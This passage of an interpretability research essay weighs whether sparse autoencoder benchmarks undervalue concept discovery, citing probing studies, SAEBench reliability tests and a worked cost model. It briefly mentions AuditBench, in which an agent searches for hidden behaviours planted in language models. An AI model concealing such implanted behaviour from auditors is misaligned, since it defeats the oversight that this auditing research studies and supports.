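Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, drew a narrower conclusion. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but copying activations from one run into another showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. Likewise, steering at the line break worked in Gemma but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where steering worked only at the last word of the first line. Those two models may simply look back at that word when producing the rhyme, which wouldn't require a plan.

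Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four small open models. Adding rhyme features there made the injected word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin doesn't treat this as a refutation, because the original model was far larger and its features were chosen differently. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also reports that models often identify a rhyme in advance but rarely plan far ahead.

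These studies support Peng and colleagues' claim that researchers can test a discovery without the tool that produced it. They also show that rhyme is a weak example of something only a dictionary could find. Anyone who wondered whether models plan rhymes could have collected rhyming lines and trained a probe, as Ma and Rui did.

Arithmetic is a better example. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues describe how the same model adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the sum while others compute that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also fired on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. A probe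 could detect such sums, but almost no one would think to look for them in a bibliography.

### Not measuring discovery and undervaluing it

These benchmarks don't measure discovery, since none of them requires a method to propose an unknown concept that answers a question. The stronger claim, that they systematically undervalue discovery, is true only if their scores are also a poor guide to success at it, because a test can predict an ability it doesn't measure.

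No published study seems to have measured both benchmark scores and success at discovery across a large set of dictionaries. The closest is David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which tested three of SAEBench's measures on artificial activations with 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries and measured how closely their features matched the true directions. Dictionaries with a better match tended to score higher on sparse probing, which detects concepts with a few features. When each concept combined a common direction with a rare one, the rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on how many features the probe could use.

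Spurious correlation removal, the benchmark based on SHIFT, was much less reliable. Its correlation with the match was 0.65 when it ablated ten features but −0.64 when it ablated 500. Even with ten ablated, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Discovery requires someone to select, describe and verify a feature, so a match with the true directions doesn't count as discovery. But a dictionary can't reveal a concept it hasn't learned, so probing scores are probably some evidence about discovery. They are of little use for comparing good dictionaries. On concepts that consisted of one common direction, almost every trained dictionary scored above 0.99 with 16 features, although the dictionaries' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

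SAEBench's measures also rank dictionaries differently. Chanin found that the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for very different dictionaries and 0.08 for dictionaries that differed in only one setting. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore recommends reporting each measure with its uncertainty instead of trusting an overall ranking. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) compared published scores with a theory of when features should mix several concepts, and found that no widely used measure clearly followed it.

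*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical trials, compared SAE features, random directions and neurons on both kinds of task. On known attributes, the SAE features had an average F1 of 0.399, random directions 0.221 and neurons 0.137. The study also tested newly proposed concept names for predicting whether a trial would be completed. Names from the SAE passed verification significantly more often than names from random directions ($z = 5.1$) or neurons ($z = 3.4$). If each set supplied a similar number of names, neurons must have done better than random directions here, the reverse of their order on known attributes. The SAE came first on both tasks, which is some evidence that known-concept scores can predict discovery, but three sets are too few to estimate a correlation.

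When Movva and colleagues replaced the dictionary in HypotheSAEs with the raw embeddings, the predictive score hardly changed, but the number of significant hypotheses fell by a third. Prediction scores alone would not have shown most of what the dictionary contributed. So benchmarks can undervalue discovery in particular cases, but there isn't enough evidence to say they do so systematically.

### When a worse detector finds more

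An invented example shows how a dictionary could lose on a benchmark and still find more in practice. Suppose that a probe detects 95% of the cases of a concept, but researchers think of that concept only 20% of the time. A dictionary surfaces the concept 40% of the time, and its feature detects 80% of the cases. If $s$ is the chance that the concept comes up and $d$ is the share of cases detected once it has, the expected share of cases found is

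$$F = s\,d$$

The probe finds $0.20 \times 0.95 = 19\%$ and the dictionary finds $0.40 \times 0.80 = 32\%$. A benchmark of known concepts supplies both methods with the concept, which sets $s$ to 1, so the probe scores higher, 95% to 80%.

The break-even point is where the two products are equal:

$$s_{\mathrm{probe}} = \frac{s_{\mathrm{dict}}\, d_{\mathrm{dict}}}{d_{\mathrm{probe}}} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.80}{0.95} \approx 0.337$$

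If researchers think of the concept more than about a third of the time, the probe finds more than the dictionary. To match the probe, the dictionary has to surface the concept at least $0.95/0.80 \approx 1.19$ times as often as researchers think of it themselves.

Measured detection scores suggest a similar ratio. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, supervised probes had an average F1 of 0.974 and the best SAE peaked at about 0.88. If F1 stands in for $d$, the ratio is 1.11. $s$ is much harder to estimate. AuditBench measures something close to it, since its agent has to think of the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model they tested, so the dictionary barely raised $s$ on those models.

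Researchers can, however, combine the two methods by using the dictionary to find the concept, then labeling examples and training a probe. This raises the share of cases they find from the dictionary's 32% to $0.40 \times 0.95 = 38\%$. If they also use their own ideas, and the two sources succeed independently, the concept comes up $1 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 52\%$ of the time and they find about 49% of the cases. The dictionary's weakness as a detector then hardly matters, but its usefulness depends on how it compares with other sources of ideas. A language model that proposed the concept half the time would let them find 47.5% of the cases without a dictionary.

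### Discovery still needs some detection

One objection is that discovery relies on detection, so a poor detector should be poor at discovery. Peng and colleagues reply that verification doesn't need the feature. But selection still depends on it, because the feature is the only measure of the concept at that stage.

Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 1,000 texts, and the outcome of interest follows 60% of the texts with the concept and 40% of the others. A perfect feature shows a difference of 20 percentage points, or about 3.8 standard errors. If the feature fires on only half of the texts with the concept, the difference is still 19 points, but because it is based on fewer texts, it is only 2.6 standard errors. If the feature fires on all 100 texts with the concept and on 100 without it, the difference falls to 10 points, also about 2.6 standard errors.

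In a search through thousands of features, 2.6 standard errors wouldn't stand out. But slightly more than doubling the number of texts would restore the original strength of evidence in either case. So an imperfect feature can still lead to a discovery if there is enough data, as Peng and colleagues claim. When data are scarce, a benchmark that measures detection is more relevant to discovery than they suggest.

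### Failed searches and hindsight

Published discoveries rarely come with a count of the searches that found nothing. If 20 teams search and only the four that find something publish, the literature contains four successes and no failures, although the success rate was 20%. Verifying each discovered concept guards against false discoveries, but it doesn't measure $s$, how often a search succeeds. The finding that planned words appeared in about half of the poems is a rare example of a reported success rate.

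Peng and colleagues also drew their distinction after seeing the results it explains. Smith and colleagues had already seen promise in discovery when they announced Google DeepMind's move away from SAE research, listing model auditing and hypothesis generation among the "signs of life". This is useful support because the team had just lost confidence in SAEs, but they too had seen early results.

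Later studies are a better test, and their results are mixed. Jiang and colleagues' dictionary found the odd phrase in Tulu-3's training data, which their language model baseline missed. But SAEs helped little in AuditBench, where the investigator does not know the hidden behaviour. SAEs have also helped with some known concepts, as in Arad and colleagues' improved steering, and Peng and colleagues now acknowledge these exceptions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg cite the 2025 version of the position paper as *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. The 2026 version dropped the second half of that title and says that SAEs may also be useful for known concepts.

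Because "unknown" depends on what the researcher could have specified, researchers can also easily count a success as discovery afterwards, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with the CCP feature. Asking researchers to write down their guesses before the search would prevent this. It would also give an estimate of how often they think of the concept unaided, which was 20% in the invented example.

Hindsight can also make a dictionary look less useful than it was. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ordinary probes on their faulty datasets only after they had learned from SAE features what to look for, so their test doesn't show that they would have found the problems with probes alone. Smith and colleagues say more cautiously that they could plausibly have found their own dataset's faults without SAEs, given more time.

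### Other ways to propose concepts

A more serious objection to the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery is that language models, unlike probes, can also propose concepts. Peng and colleagues reply that HypotheSAEs produced more significant hypotheses than prompting did. But Kempf and colleagues later found that prompting was competitive for comparing two models, so the advantage doesn't extend to every discovery task.

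*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) found the opposite of HypotheSAEs on a related task. Its method, HARP, is a tool-using agent that needs no training. The task was to use the average of the model's activations to list the concepts in passages from bills and Wikipedia articles. A language model judged how important the listed concepts were and how much of the passage they covered, then repeated the comparison with human-annotated concepts. HARP beat both an SAE and an activation oracle on every measure for both sets of texts.

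This task used a published SAE, whereas for HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues trained a new dictionary for each collection. It also had no outcome to explain, so the methods had to summarise a passage instead of finding which of many concepts predicts an outcome. A dictionary may still be better at searching a large collection, which a language model can't read all at once. But researchers have to show that advantage for each kind of task, against a capable language model with a similar budget.

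### Whether known concepts matter more

Someone could accept all of Peng and colleagues' premises and still think the negative results matter more, because the most important practical tasks involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues respond to this view by listing open questions in which the concept is unknown, such as which details of a court hearing influence a judge's bail decision, which symptoms in medical records predict a patient's outcome, and what undesirable behaviours language models have.

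Whether these benchmarks undervalue discovery depends on whether the user already knows what to look for. A company that wants to block harmful requests does, and Smith and colleagues recommend linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor for them. A hospital that wants to know why a classifier fails on some patients doesn't have a concept to train a probe on. The negative results should discourage the company from using an SAE, but the hospital can learn very little from them.

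### A fair test of discovery

A benchmark for discovery would need unknown patterns of two kinds, planted and natural. Researchers know what they planted, so they can measure how many planted patterns each method finds and how this changes as the patterns become rarer. Some collections should have nothing planted, to show how often a method reports a pattern that isn't there. Natural patterns are also needed because planted ones may be unusually tidy. Nobody has a complete list of the natural patterns, but researchers could pool every finding that passes verification and score each method on its share of the pool. If all the methods together find 40 real patterns and the dictionary finds 22 of them, its relative recall is 55%.

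The people or agents searching shouldn't know the answers, and nobody should tune a tool on the patterns used in the final test. This rules out scoring a dictionary by its best feature for a labelled concept, as *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* does with image categories. That method tests whether the dictionary contains a concept, but a searcher without labels would still have to notice the matching feature among thousands of others. In *SAE-Audit*, for comparison, 58 known attributes had a feature with an F1 above 0.5, and 53 still did when only named features counted.

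Benchmarks should also score each stage of a discovery separately. *ExplorationBench* (2026), which tests how AI systems explore artificial worlds with unfamiliar rules, records what a system chooses to test, which rules it reports and whether it can use them on new tasks. These three results diverged in its experiments. Similarly, a dictionary could contain the right feature, but the searcher could fail to select it or describe it wrongly.

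Verifying what a feature represents requires new texts, including some that nearly fit the concept. The scoring in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) would suit a test of discovery, although the benchmark itself isn't one, because its AI agents look for features that match a given concept. For Portuguese, it tested the agents' chosen features on eight new sentences that should activate them and twelve contrasting ones that shouldn't. Features that had looked promising in the agents' own tests often did worse on these. Success depended more on whether the agents designed informative counterexamples than on how much they searched.

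Every method should have the same budget, including human time and the cost of checking false leads. Suppose a dictionary search costs $10 and returns 200 candidates, each of which costs $1 to check, and six are real. The cost per discovery is $(10 + 200)/6 = \$35$. A language model that costs $100 to run, returns 20 candidates and finds five real patterns costs $(100 + 20)/5 = \$24$ per discovery. The dictionary finds more real patterns and its search is cheaper, but it costs more overall. Training the dictionary would add to its cost, though researchers could spread that over every search that uses it.

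Three existing tests already meet some of these conditions:

| Condition | AuditBench | Jiang and colleagues' planted patterns | HypotheSAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted or hidden answers | 14 behaviours | Patterns in 0.1% to 1% of texts | Categories of articles and bills |
| Natural unknowns | Not scored | Separate examples, not scored | Headlines, reviews and speeches |
| Blinded search | Yes | Only for the language model | Yes, by an automatic procedure |
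| Rivals without a dictionary | Chat alone and 11 other tools | One language model | Three other methods |
| False leads | Not penalised within ten guesses | Share of relevant pairs | Share of hypotheses that pass |
| Budget | Same for the agent, but excludes tool output | Unequal | Costs reported, but equal data only for headlines |

HypotheSAEs comes closest to meeting all of these criteria and is one of the clearest successes for dictionaries, although its developers ran that comparison themselves. Jiang and colleagues did measure false leads in their test with planted texts, and found that the share of relevant pairs among the dictionary's candidates rose as they planted more texts.

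Researchers could also test whether scores on known concepts predict success at discovery by running a discovery benchmark on dictionaries that already have SAEBench scores. About 30 dictionaries would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and SAEBench covers more than 200.
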